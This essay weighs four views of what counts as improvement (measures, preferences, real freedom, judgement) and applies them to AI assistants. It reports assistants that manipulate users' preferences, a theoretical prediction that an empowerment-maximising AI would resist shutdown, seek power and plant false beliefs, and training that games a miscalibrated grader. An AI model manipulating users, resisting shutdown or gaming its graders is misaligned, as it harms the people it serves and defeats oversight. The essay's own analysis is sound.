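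Carroll and colleagues find that existing methods can reward systems for influencing what people want. Recommendation systems that maximise clicks over time come close to scoring each moment by what the person wants then. Training on human ratings can resemble scoring by what people want at the end, since they rate an answer after reading it. In the paper's example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later one at +100. A system that scores each moment by what Bob wants then, and plans more than two steps ahead, will always convert him.

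Making a system plan less far ahead doesn't reliably solve the problem. Clickbait gets clicks immediately and loses users' trust only later, so a system that plans further ahead may avoid it.

Ruth's numbers could stay the same if the outings were trips to a casino and the assistant spent its evening of persuasion helping her lose her taste for gambling. Many people would then side with the later Ruth. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob, that the arithmetic may not show whether a change in someone's wants is legitimate. Anyone who calls one change help and the other manipulation has to explain the difference without relying on the size of Ruth's eventual satisfaction, which is the same in both cases.

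Giving weight to both sets of wants still leaves a choice about how much each should count, and Ruth's wants alone don't settle it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal that a person whose values change should be guided by a weighted combination of her past, present and future values. If Ruth's earlier and later wants count equally, outings score higher, with 12 to persuasion's 11. If the later wants count for 60%, persuasion scores 12.8 and wins.

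### Whether AI should aim at preferences at all

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the problem starts earlier, with treating preferences as basic. A preference ranks one option above another but doesn't include the reason. Ruth might prefer outings for the company or to escape a noisy neighbour, and an assistant given only her ranking can't predict what she would want if the neighbour moved away. They argue that people usually work out their preferences from reasons and values, such as friendship or honesty, and that an AI system needs to understand those reasons and values.

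They also argue that some preferences are incomplete. Someone might have to choose between staying poor in a democracy and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to rank the two, but they aren't tied, because a slightly better salary abroad needn't settle the choice. Standard utility functions can't represent this because they give each option a number, so one option must be better or the two must be equal.

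Adding up different people's preferences causes further problems. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that if a planner and every individual obey the usual axioms of rational choice, and the planner prefers whatever everyone prefers, then the planner must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. But the theorem doesn't fix the weights, and it doesn't apply to people whose preferences are incomplete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that it matters what people think they are being asked. Most users might say they would enjoy an AI that writes copyrighted stories, without meaning that it would be right to build one. The answer might be to give copyright holders a veto.

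They would still let AI systems maximise a score in narrow tasks, such as buying groceries, where people can easily weigh cost against quality. For a general assistant, they propose a standard of good assistance agreed on by everyone with a stake in it. A good assistant would admit when it doesn't know what Ruth wants. It would help her make an informed decision without pretending that hard choices have a single best answer. It would also let her values change without manipulating them.

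Later papers have mostly developed this criticism. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes "thick models of value" for both AI and institutions. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) discusses the charge that developers have replaced values with preferences, and traces the practice to economics. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if satisfying expressed preferences is the only test, we can't tell a system that respects people from one that shapes what they want, which is the difficulty with Ruth's assistant.

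Other work suggests that the alternative is hard too. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI system should follow some changes in a person's moral preferences and ignore others, but that developers need to know what caused a change before they can choose the right method. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho (2026) reports that people define even truthfulness, a value nearly everyone seems to share, in conflicting ways. Asking people to agree on values instead of preferences won't remove such disagreements.

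A defender of preferences can add that an agreed standard of good assistance still depends on what people want, in this case which rules they want. That seems right, and it supports part of the view, because nobody should impose the rules on people who would reject them. But what people would accept also depends on what they have learned to expect and who has been persuading them. If Ruth would want a rule against being talked out of her friendships, even by an assistant that could leave her more satisfied, she cares about keeping that choice open as well as getting what she wants.

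## The view that improvement is more real freedom

If Ruth's assistant let her friendships lapse, she would lose something even if she no longer wanted to go out, because she couldn't return to those friendships if she changed her mind. On this view, a change is an improvement if it leaves people more able to live in ways they have reason to value, whether or not they use the chance. Sen developed the idea as the capability approach, and the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum built a theory of justice on it.

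### What people can do and be

Sen uses "functionings" for the things a person does or is, such as eating well or seeing friends, and "capabilities" for the functionings a person could really achieve. Nussbaum, in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, describes capabilities as what people are "actually able to do and to be". In one of Sen's best-known examples, a person who is fasting and a person who is starving both go without food, but only the person who is fasting could eat.

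Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, asked what people who believe in equality should want to make equal. Making resources equal isn't enough because, as Sen pointed out, people differ in health, body and climate, and so in what they can do with the same goods. Suppose the council gives Joan and her neighbour £857 each, and each has a sister who lives forty miles away. The neighbour can visit 21 times by train at £40 return. Joan can't climb the station steps, so she needs a taxi at £280 return and can visit three times.

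A lift at the station might do more for Joan than another £857, but only if she can also bear the journey. In ETHOS's *Interview with Martha C Nussbaum* (2007), Nussbaum describes a capability as combining "internal formation with external possibility".

A council that takes this view doesn't have to decide how anyone should live. It can find out whether Arthur can get to the outings and has someone to go with, then let him decide whether to go, even if it doesn't know whether he wants quiet or company. It can also treat Joan's pain without overruling her wish for a bigger television, since she remains free to stay in and watch it. Nussbaum (2014) argues that capabilities leave room for many religious and secular ideas of a good life, and that having them around encourages people to hope for more.

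However, freedom is harder to observe than income or satisfaction. A survey can record that Arthur stayed in, but it can't easily record what else he could have done.

### Counting options

*Freedom counts* (Ferreira et al.) explains that economists usually rank a set of options by the best one in it. On this approach, if Joan would choose to stay at home anyway, she loses nothing when every other option disappears. *Freedom of Choice* (Sen, 1987) distinguishes this instrumental role of freedom, as a means to getting a good option, from its intrinsic value. Anyone who thinks freedom matters in itself needs another way to compare sets of options.

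Pattanaik and Xu (1990) started from three axioms. In plain words:

- Any two sets with only one option each offer the same freedom, because neither offers a choice.
- Two different options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

Suppose one person can only go to the lunch club and another only to the cinema. They are equally free by the first axiom. If both can now also go swimming, the third axiom makes {club, swimming} equal to {cinema, swimming}. The first axiom also makes {swimming} equal to {chess}, and adding the cinema to both makes {cinema, swimming} equal to {cinema, chess}. So {club, swimming} equals {cinema, chess}, although they share no options. The same steps work for larger sets, and the second and third axioms together make every extra option a gain. The only ranking that satisfies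 all three axioms is a count of the options, a principle that Pattanaik and Xu themselves call naive.

Sen objected that a person choosing among three options she considers bad, awful and gruesome would then be as free as one choosing among three she considers good, excellent and superb. If Joan can choose among three treatments that would all relieve her pain, she has more freedom worth wanting than if all three would make it worse. This casts doubt on the first axiom, since someone who has to do what she would have chosen anyway seems freer than someone who has to do what she dreads. The third axiom also looks doubtful when options are nearly identical, since a second minibus to the same lunch club, differing only in colour, would then count as adding as much freedom as swimming lessons.

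Still, when Ferreira et al. asked people in several countries to rank sets of options by freedom, a large majority used rules based on size. They varied much more in how they ranked the same sets by welfare. Counting options may therefore be close to what people mean by freedom but miss much of what makes freedom good for them.

An obvious fix is to ignore options that no sensible person would take, but this is hard to do consistently. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* sets out five conditions that all look reasonable and gives a counterexample in which they can't all hold. One condition is that an option adds no value if every rational person must rank it below those already available. Another is that a larger set of options never has less value.

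### Freedom as influence

Researchers who study artificial agents reached a similar idea through information theory. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, defined an agent's empowerment as the capacity of the channel from its actions to what it later senses. This is how much difference its actions could make to its later situation:

E = max I(A; S′)

Here A is the action, S′ is the later state as the agent's sensors register it, and I is their mutual information, the number of bits of information that one provides about the other. The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions because empowerment measures the influence an agent could have, even if it never uses it, as Salge, Glackin and Polani explain in *Empowerment – an Introduction* (2013).

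Suppose a taxi driver will reliably take Joan to any of 16 places. Her empowerment is log₂ 16, or 4 bits. If the driver ignores her and picks a place at random, she may still end up at any of the 16, but her empowerment is zero. The measure therefore distinguishes being able to choose a destination from having a chance of getting there. When each action has a guaranteed result, though, empowerment is just the logarithm of the number of outcomes she can reach, so Sen's objection applies again. A choice of three good treatments gives Joan the same empowerment as a choice of three bad ones, about 1.6 bits.

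### Assistants that aim to empower people

Empowerment appeals to AI researchers partly because an assistant that aimed at it wouldn't need to work out what its user wants. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) tried this with an assistant that suggests code. Such assistants often suggest a large block containing one wrong assumption, which the programmer then has to find and fix.

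Ellis and colleagues took 4,138 programming problems with solutions that a language model had written in place of a human programmer. They cut each solution at a random point and used the untrained assistant to estimate how predictable the next lines were. They then trained the assistant to supply the predictable part and stop, so that the programmer would make the next real decision.

In a double-blind test, 18 people tried this assistant and an untrained one with a limit on the length of its suggestions. 78% said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. More of them also found its suggestions more relevant, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

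The study was small and used only competition problems. It also tested an empowerment objective by asking people what they preferred, and the training used predictability as a rough substitute for empowerment. The result suggests that programmers like an assistant that stops before making decisions for them, but it doesn't show whether they had more freedom afterwards.

Preferences may be a poor guide here. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, warns that optimising for users' short-term satisfaction may encourage behaviour that undermines their long-term empowerment. Ruth's assistant undermined hers when it persuaded her that she was happier alone.

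### Which options, how many, and whose

If AI lets everyone do more things, the number of options rises by definition. Every new technology would pass a test that only counts options, so the test is of little use for deciding which technologies are improvements. People who hold this view must therefore say which options are worth having.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example of how badly an assistant can go wrong without an answer. A person has four possible goals and three moves. The assistant can either give her a board of seven switches that do nothing useful or let her reach any of the goals. With the board, she can flip one switch or none at each move, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. With the goals within reach, she can achieve one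 of the four at one of the three moves, or do nothing, which gives 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits. Empowerment is measured in these bits, so an assistant that maximises hers gives her the switches.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure closer to Sen's idea. For each goal g that a person might have, they estimate C(g), the chance that she would reach it if she tried, with a discount for delay. Her power is then:

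I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

They argue for setting ζ to 2, which favours reliable options. If Joan can be sure of reaching any of four places, she has 2 bits. If each trip has a 50% chance of success, the sum is 4 × 0.5² = 1, and she has 0 bits. The useless switches no longer raise the assistant's score, because they don't bring her closer to any goal.

But someone still has to supply the goals, and the formula weights them all equally. If the list includes making Joan's pain worse, a reliable way to worsen it counts as much as a reliable way to relieve it. Heitzig and Potham deliberately include a wide range of goals so that the AI system doesn't have to infer what anyone wants. This protects Joan from an assistant that assumes too narrow a set of goals for her, but it also means that Sen's objection applies again.

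More options can also make choosing harder. Heitzig and Potham model a person who is more likely to make a mistake as the number of options grows. Suppose Joan is 21 times as likely to pick the option she intends as any particular other one. The table shows how her power changes as options are added, ignoring delay.

| Options | Chance she gets what she means | Bits from counting options | Bits on Heitzig and Potham's measure |
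|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 84% | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 52.5% | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 17.5% | 6.6 | 1.6 |

Joan's power is highest with 20 options, and she has less with 100 than with five. These numbers come from calculations about an imaginary chooser, so they can't show how many options real people can handle. An AI could help Joan search a long menu, although she would then depend on how it presented the choices. The model also leaves out burdens unrelated to mistakes. For example, once Joan can travel, her sister may be hurt if she doesn't visit, and Joan can no longer say that visiting is impossible.

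One person's new options can also reduce someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, placed a simulated user, a bystander and an assistant on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. They trained the assistant to increase the user's empowerment, then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. They tested four versions of the assistant on 100 layouts each, and the bystander had less empowerment than under random action in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on the version. Some assistants stopped on the square the bystander was trying to reach. In another layout, the assistant left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing it would not have helped the user.

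Assistants that tried to infer the user's goal did no better. When the assistant could also freeze the bystander for three turns, the goal-inferring version reduced the bystander's empowerment in 96% of layouts, compared with 27% for the empowerment version. Yang and colleagues think the goal-inferring version treated the bystander's movements as interference, while the empowerment version expected the bystander to move about and had less reason to stop it.

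They also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's. This raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. These are tiny worlds with simple simulated people, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a real assistant would have these effects. But the conflict is familiar. For example, an assistant that always books the best meeting room for a manager leaves everyone else with fewer rooms.

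Anyone who adds people's power together must also decide how much each person's should count. Heitzig and Potham give far more weight to people who have little power. At one setting of their formula, if four people each have a choice between two things, no gain for three of them can make up for the fourth losing that choice. People will reject that setting if they think a very large gain for many could justify a small loss for one.

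Heitzig and Potham also list what such an AI system might do wrong. It would usually stop people from destroying it, because they would then permanently lose its help. It might also gain more power for itself than for them, or give them false beliefs about one another if this helped them reach their goals. These are predictions from theory, since Heitzig and Potham haven't yet tested the full objective on real people.

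### A list or public reasoning

Nussbaum argues that capabilities can guide a theory of justice only if we specify which ones are most important to protect. She lists ten: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation with others; living with other species; play; and control over one's political and material surroundings. In her view, a just society must bring everyone up to a threshold on each.

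The list gives more weight to Joan's ability to leave the house than to a thousand new ways to arrange the icons on a phone. It also partly answers whose options count, because a government can't excuse leaving one person below the threshold by pointing to large gains for people already above it.

But Nussbaum writes in *Creating Capabilities* that the theory offers no comprehensive assessment of a society's quality of life, "even for comparative purposes". A council can use Nussbaum's list of capabilities to find people it has failed, but not to learn whether life has improved for people already well above the threshold. In a rich country, much of what AI adds may go to those people.

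Sen thinks a list of capabilities should always stay open to revision, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* notes. In *Human Rights and Capabilities*, he objects to theorists fixing a full list in advance without public discussion. On his approach, the people concerned would argue in public about which capabilities matter and how much. They could then respond to changes nobody foresaw. Before computers made decisions about benefits, for example, few people would have thought to list the ability to speak to a human official.

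Public reasoning has risks too. Joan has been indoors for six years and may not come to the meeting, and a majority could decide that her mobility costs too much. A fixed list protects her better against that, but somebody still had to decide that mobility belonged on it and has to decide whether three taxi rides a year are enough. If Joan's neighbours disagree about the taxi rides, counting her options again won't settle it, and they will have to give each other reasons.

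## The view that no fixed measure can replace judgement

Suppose Joan's neighbours agree that the council should pay for three taxi rides a year for anyone who can't use the station. In March her sister falls seriously ill, and by April Joan has used all three. Most people would want an official to give her a fourth. The council could add a clause about sick relatives, but next year somebody will need a fourth ride for a reason nobody thought to include.

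People who hold this view expect that to keep happening. They think measures and rules are useful, but somebody who knows the case must be free to decide whether the measure still reflects what matters. People can give reasons for calling a change an improvement, but they can't write a formula in advance that will settle every such question.

### Why institutions prefer numbers that travel

The English once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) takes this example from the historian Theodore Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995). A king who granted each soldier a hide gave them all roughly the same living, while ten acres each might have made one soldier comfortable and left another hungry. But only local people knew the soil and weather well enough to say how big a hide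 was. A distant official could check ten acres, so governments moved to the acre as they centralised.

Porter argues that detailed descriptions are hard to use outside the setting they were written for. A teacher's written comments on an essay make sense to someone who knows the pupil and the subject, but an employer with 500 applicants can't compare 500 sets of comments. A grade leaves out most of what the teacher noticed, which is why strangers can understand it and a computer can average it. Nguyen cites a history of American grading by Jack Schneider and Ethan Hutt, who found that schools standardised grades largely to suit administrators and employers.

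The political scientist James C. Scott made a similar argument about governments in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). He called the parts of the world that officials can record and compare "legible". His best-known case is German forestry. From the late eighteenth century, foresters who wanted a steady income from timber replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, often Norway spruce, which were easy to count and cut. The first crop did very well, but later ones grew less well, partly because clearing the undergrowth and dead wood had damaged the soil. Villagers also lost grazing and firewood that had never appeared in the timber tables. For decades, anyone who judged the change by timber alone would have called it a success.

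argmin's *The Quantification Trap*, a 2026 essay by the computer scientist Benjamin Recht, describes how a convenient summary becomes a goal. People who know a situation at first hand turn it into numbers so that distant decision-makers can follow. The numbers seem objective because everyone counts in the same way, and this gives them authority, so anyone who objects can look irrational. Eventually people try to maximise them.

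Recht calls all this almost trite and asks why institutions still side with "the data". His answer is partly that numbers have real benefits, since they give strangers a shared way to set a goal and work towards it, and partly that computers now count so much automatically that people hardly notice it.

### Value capture

Nguyen worries most about people adopting such numbers as their own values. A relative of his went on holiday in Europe with two friends who wore step counters. The friends wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily goals. Nguyen doubts that they ever decided steps mattered more than art or friendship.

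Nguyen gives three conditions for what he calls value capture. A person or group has values that are rich and subtle, or still forming; their surroundings offer a simpler, explicit version, often a number; and that version, unaltered, comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life. This can happen to governments too. The committee behind the Human Development Index published it with a long report that described the ranking as a gross oversimplification. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whom Nguyen cites, governments largely ignored the report and came to care deeply about their rank, although a better one brought no concrete reward.

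People can use a measure without value capture. Someone who wants to feel better in her body might count steps for three months, ask herself whether it has helped, and stop if it hasn't. She is still judging the measure by her fuller idea of health. But value capture can also happen without the person noticing. An academic may sincerely say that she cares about truth while judging every paper she writes by its citations. Nguyen calls this application capture, because she still describes her value in the old words but uses the number to apply it. Management researchers have run experiments on a similar confusion of measure and goal, which they call "surrogation".

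Nguyen argues that captured values fit people badly. His case doesn't depend on anyone being forced to adopt them, since many people buy step counters because they want the motivation. He doesn't object to values that come from outside either, since everyone gets some from parents and friends. Following the philosopher Elijah Millgram, he thinks people find good values by trying them out, noticing whether life under them is absorbing or dull, and adjusting. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried to work his way up the standard scale of difficulty and was miserable. He began to enjoy climbing when he looked instead for elegant climbs that he could do with control, though other climbers thrive on the scale.

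An institution can't let each person adjust its measure in this way, because the number has to mean the same thing everywhere. People who adopt the measure unaltered therefore give up the adjustment that would have made it suit them. Nguyen says this loss is sometimes worth accepting, and the philosopher Sven Neth has since used decision theory to support the warning.

One difficulty is that a captured person may be happy, and Nguyen accepts that she can be wholehearted and full of energy. If we judge a value by how life feels under it, someone content with counting steps passes the test, and so would Ruth after her assistant had persuaded her that she preferred being alone. Nguyen can answer that another value would have suited the captured person even better. But she can't easily know that without trying the other value, and her step counter gives her little reason to look for one.

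Numbers are also attractive in themselves. In *The Score* (2026), Nguyen writes that scoring systems "offer us relief from the painful complexity of life" (quoted in The Irish Times' *Netflix recommendations, IQ scores and Duolingo streaks*). They give people a clear goal and an easy way to explain themselves to others.

Nguyen used to think metrics were simply terrible. In an interview about the book with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, he says that their usefulness and their drawbacks are "inextricably connected", because removing context makes a number easy to share. His claim is about the measures that reach the top of a large institution, and he doesn't rule out a subtle science that could measure companionship or curiosity. If the council's charity developed an excellent two-hour interview about loneliness, a ministry comparing 300 councils would probably still ask for a single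 score.

That makes the search for a better measure less promising, even when people choose the measure themselves. Nguyen gives a slightly fictionalised example from his own university, where humanities staff worked together to defend their departments. They chose two targets themselves, 5% more posts and a 20% increase in the representation of people of colour. Nguyen would have liked to push for creative work as well, but it was left out because nobody could see how a changing set of representatives would track creativity over the years.

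Nguyen's remedy is to set different values at different scales, which he calls value federalism. Cutting carbon emissions needs a precise target that millions of people share. Fitness, music and family life mostly don't need one, so people can work out, alone or in small groups, what they want from them. A national target for hospital waiting times could therefore make sense even if a national score for companionship would not. Deciding which values belong at which level still takes judgement.

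### Cruelty and chess

Two older philosophical arguments for the view do not depend on how institutions work. The English philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), called concepts such as courage and cruelty "thick" because they describe and evaluate at once. If Arthur's niece calls one of the charity's visitors cruel, she is both describing his behaviour and condemning it. "Good" and "wrong" are thin because they evaluate a thing without describing it much.

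If the charity wanted to count cruel remarks, it might define a cruel remark as one that hurts a client when the visitor knew it would. This would include gently telling Arthur that his brother has died. The charity could make an exception for things a client needs to hear, but deciding what Arthur needs to hear takes the kind of judgement that the definition was supposed to replace. Some philosophers, including John McDowell, have argued that this problem is general. They say that someone who couldn't see the point of condemning cruelty wouldn't know how to apply the word to new cases, however many examples they had studied. Others, such as Simon Blackburn, think we can separate what the word describes from the attitude it expresses.

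A measure can still be useful without defining cruelty. A checklist that agreed with experienced visitors in 95 cases out of 100 could help train new visitors. But the charity would need experienced visitors' judgements to establish that rate of agreement, and would have to ask them again when the work changed.

The other argument comes from *After Virtue* (1981) by the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. He imagines teaching chess to a child who doesn't much want to play, so he offers her sweets for playing and more for winning. As long as she wants only the sweets, she has no reason not to cheat. In time she may come to care about what chess itself offers, such as a particular kind of analytical skill and imagination, and then cheating would defeat her own purpose.

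MacIntyre calls these goods internal to a practice. People can get them only by taking part in that practice or one like it, and those without the experience can't judge them well. Money and prestige are external goods, which people can get in many other ways. He thought that practices need institutions to survive, but that institutions are concerned with external goods and can corrupt the practices they support. For example, a chess federation needs ratings to organise tournaments, but a player who agrees to quick draws to protect her rating has begun to put an external good ahead of the internal goods of chess.

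But experienced people can also be badly wrong about their own practice. Doctors bled patients for centuries with great confidence. In the 1830s the French physician Pierre Louis compared the records of pneumonia patients and found by counting that bleeding did much less good than his colleagues believed. They hadn't learned this from their training. The patients also had a stake in the answer, whether or not they understood medicine as doctors did.

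### Checking people's judgement

Judgement can be unfair in ways that nobody sees in a single case. Suppose requests for extra taxi rides are divided at random between two council officers. One approves 60 of her 100 and the other approves 35 of his. Every refusal letter may give a sensible reason. Only the totals show that some residents were probably refused because of which officer handled their request. The same kind of count could show that an officer refuses one ethnic group more often than others.

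Experts' predictions are often disappointing too. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies comparing experts with simple statistical formulas on questions such as who would succeed in training or break parole. The formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them. This is strong evidence against trusting experts to make such predictions unaided. It is less relevant to the choice between the clinic and the charity, because people disagree about which result would be a success there.

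Judgement is also slow. If a country makes two million benefit decisions a year, and each takes half an hour, it needs about 600 officials working full time. A formula could do the work overnight. Language models, the AI systems that read and write text, may weaken this objection, since they can read Joan's letter and write a reasoned answer in seconds. But if one model decides every case, its blind spots will affect the whole country. Decisions would still be standardised, and they would be harder to challenge than those made by a formula, which anyone can read.

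People who favour judgement can check it in several ways. Joan could ask for reasons and appeal to a new panel, although this mostly helps people confident enough to complain. The two officers could review a sample of each other's decisions, but colleagues with the same training may share the same prejudices. Residents could also discuss the policy together. Nguyen considers the political theorist Hélène Landemore's argument that democratic deliberation leads to better laws because it draws on what different citizens know. He agrees that this knowledge matters but thinks much of it gets lost as the number of people grows.

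The council could also keep counting approvals without setting a target for them. If the officers' counts differed, the council would have a reason to read their files, which might show that the stricter officer was right. This seems the best of the replies, because it would catch unfairness that appeals miss. But it is hard to sustain, because once the officers know that a gap brings an inspection, each has a reason to approve about as many requests as the other, and the count becomes a target. Nguyen notes that many cases of value capture start with someone using a number innocently.

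Both sides can therefore accept the same statistics. They disagree about what should happen when a careful person who has read the files reaches a different conclusion from the one the statistics support.

### Written principles for AI models

For an AI system, this view suggests writing down principles, explaining the reasons for them, and training the system to apply them with judgement. This is more practical than it used to be because language models learn what words like "cruel" mean from how people use them in a vast amount of text, so developers don't have to start with a checklist. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that set out such principles and the reasons for them.

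The January 2026 version of Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* describes two ways to guide Claude models. Developers can encourage a model to follow clear rules, or they can try to give it sound values and the judgement to apply them in context. Anthropic leans towards judgement. Its earlier constitution was a list of separate principles, but *Claude's new constitution* explains that to act well in situations nobody foresaw, models need to understand why the company wants certain behaviour. Anthropic accepts that specific rules can make a model more predictable, and it keeps a few firm prohibitions for the most serious cases.

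OpenAI relies more on explicit rules. The general principles in its *Model Spec* (2025) are to maximise users' freedom and the help they get, minimise harm, and choose sensible defaults. Instructions have five levels of authority, from "root", which nobody can override in a conversation, down through system, developer and user to "guideline". *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user who can generally have the model insult him for fun, because the policy against abuse is only a default, but can't get help making a bomb, because that boundary is a hard rule.

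The Spec also leaves room for judgement. A model acting on a user's behalf, for instance, should weigh finishing the job quickly against avoiding steps it can't undo. OpenAI adds examples of good and bad answers in borderline cases and spells out some conflicts between principles. If Ruth asks whether her speech for a friend's wedding is any good, the model should be polite, but it shouldn't tell a white lie that would leave her worse off.

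OpenAI doesn't want its models to pursue the benefit of humanity directly. If a model decided which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's idea of what is good for society, OpenAI would be deciding moral questions for everyone. The company also rejects the idea that a sufficiently intelligent model needs only the instruction "be helpful and safe". Intelligence doesn't determine which trade-offs to make, and a more detailed text gives people something definite to argue about. Still, OpenAI doubts that explicit rules will ever cover everything that matters.

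Both companies also want people to be able to read and criticise what they have written. OpenAI says its main audience is human. Anthropic says it wrote its constitution mainly for Claude. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany finds this puzzling because some passages, including the discussion of rules and principles, seem to be for human readers. The texts also change. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update on August 18 clarified how models should respond to false premises and added a section on how models should be clear about their own capabilities and limits.

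A sceptic can object that all this only hides the score. The Decoder reports that Anthropic uses its constitution to create artificial training data, but a person or another model still has to decide which examples are good enough to use. Testing raises the same problem. OpenAI has released a small set of test scenarios that covers as many of the Spec's requirements as possible, and it charts how well successive models comply with each section. It believes the rising scores mostly reflect real improvement, with a small effect from judging older models by newer policies. Even so, a team that wants to improve its next model can now aim to raise those scores.

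Suppose a model is meant to admit when it is unsure, and 30 of 100 test questions have no certain answer. A good model would express doubt about those 30 and answer the rest plainly. If the grader rewards doubt slightly too much, a model that expresses doubt about all 100 will score higher, and training will push towards it. A better grader would catch this but would make other mistakes, and training could push towards those instead. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. The developers might go on describing their goal as honesty while the grader's scores determined in practice what counted as honest, which would be application capture on the scale of a whole company.

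Defenders can reply that the written principle remains separate from the score. A user who notices the needless doubt can cite the principle, and the developers can correct the grader or rewrite the principle. With only the score, they would have no stated reason to call the top-scoring model a failure. This advantage depends on people reading enough answers to notice the problem, and a model can write far more than they can read.

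## Whether the views still agree when far more becomes possible

Most of the time, people who hold the four views could run a council together. They would argue about the clinic and the charity, but they would all agree to mend a leaking school roof and keep lead out of the water. These jobs raise the measures, give people what they want, leave them freer and look sensible to anyone who knows the town. It's less clear whether the councillors would still agree if they could do almost anything.

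In *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2018) notes that people with strong arms usually have strong grips, so the word "strong" covers both. But the person with the strongest arm is rarely the one with the strongest grip. Alexander thinks happiness is similar. Scandinavian countries come first when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when researchers ask about positive emotion, and African countries when they ask how meaningful life is.

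Everyone agrees that a healthy millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in constant pain, and children learn the word "happy" from cases like these. The cases don't show whether it means satisfied, cheerful or fulfilled, and most people never have to decide.

Alexander extends this to morality. Religious believers, people who live by strict moral rules, and utilitarians, who want the greatest total wellbeing, all approve of giving to charity and disapprove of robbing the poor. But they disagree when they follow their standards to the extreme. In a passage that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes, the utilitarian fills the universe with drugged rats, while the believer has everyone singing hymns inside giant cubes of semi-precious stone.

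### From a small gap to a large one

Suppose two standards have a correlation of 0.9 across the options people know about. If an option scores x standard deviations above average on one standard, its expected score on the other is 0.9x above average. An option that scores 3 on the first should therefore score about 2.7 on the second, and one that scores 10 should score about 9. The expected gap grows from 0.3 standard deviations to 1.

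Individual options also vary around these expected scores, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.44. The expected gap at 3 is smaller than this standard deviation and easy to miss, but at 10 it is more than twice the standard deviation.

Still, anyone who used the second standard would be delighted with an option 9 standard deviations above average, even though someone else had chosen it by the first. So this arithmetic implies only mild disagreement. But Alexander recognizes that a believer would find a universe of drugged rats abominable, not second best. He compares moral standards to train lines that share a track for several stations and then run to opposite ends of the map.

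The calculation assumes that the straight-line relation continues indefinitely and that both standards have a meaningful common scale. Both assumptions may fail in ethics. A standard deviation depends on which options one includes, and nobody has a list of all possible societies. If scores followed a bell curve, an option 10 standard deviations above the mean would appear about once in 10²³ tries, so nobody can have checked whether the straight line continues that far.

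Theories of wellbeing may also stop agreeing once people have plenty of health, money and education. In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) points out that the theories give similar advice today because helping people mostly means giving them these things, which are useful for almost any purpose.

Suppose the first 10 units of resources go to health, and each is worth one point to everybody. Further units buy either pleasure or knowledge, and each is worth one point only to people who value that good. Beyond health, the person in charge values only pleasure, and a second person values only knowledge. With 10 units to spend, the second person loses nothing. With 12, she gets 10 points out of a possible 12, or 83%. With 1,000, she still gets 10 points, which is 1% of what she could have had, even though neither person's values have changed.

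### Four changes

Two more theories of what makes a life go well help show where the disagreements start. Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it feels good. Objective-list theorists think things like friendship, knowledge and achievement also make a life better in themselves. The table uses life satisfaction, but someone who wants a better measure could try to build one on either theory.

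| Standard | Curing Joan's joint disease | Ending the need for effort | Raising everyone's mood directly | Creating a trillion happy digital minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better measure | Better if her score rises | Better if scores hold up without work | Better, because scores rise | Raises the total but may lower the average |
| Getting what people want | Better if she wants treatment | Better for those who want ease, worse for those who want others to need them | Better for those who want it beforehand | Adds satisfied wants, though nobody was waiting to exist |
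| Real freedom | Better, because she can go out | Better if people keep an income and can still take on hard things | Worse if they can't turn it off | Frees nobody alive now, and the new minds may not be free |
| Judgement | Better, as anyone who knows her can see | Depends on which activities keep their point | Worse where sadness is the right response | Hard to judge, because nobody has relevant experience |
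| Hedonism | Better, because she has less pain | Better unless people get bored | Better, because only feeling counts | Each life is good, but whether more are better is a separate question |
| Objective list | Better, because she can see friends and do more | Worse if people stop achieving things | Worse if friendship and knowledge suffer | Good lives only if they contain more than pleasure |

If Joan has grown used to the pain, even a cure may hardly raise her life satisfaction, and she may not ask for treatment. But these are complications in one person's case, and nobody has a principled reason to want her to stay ill.

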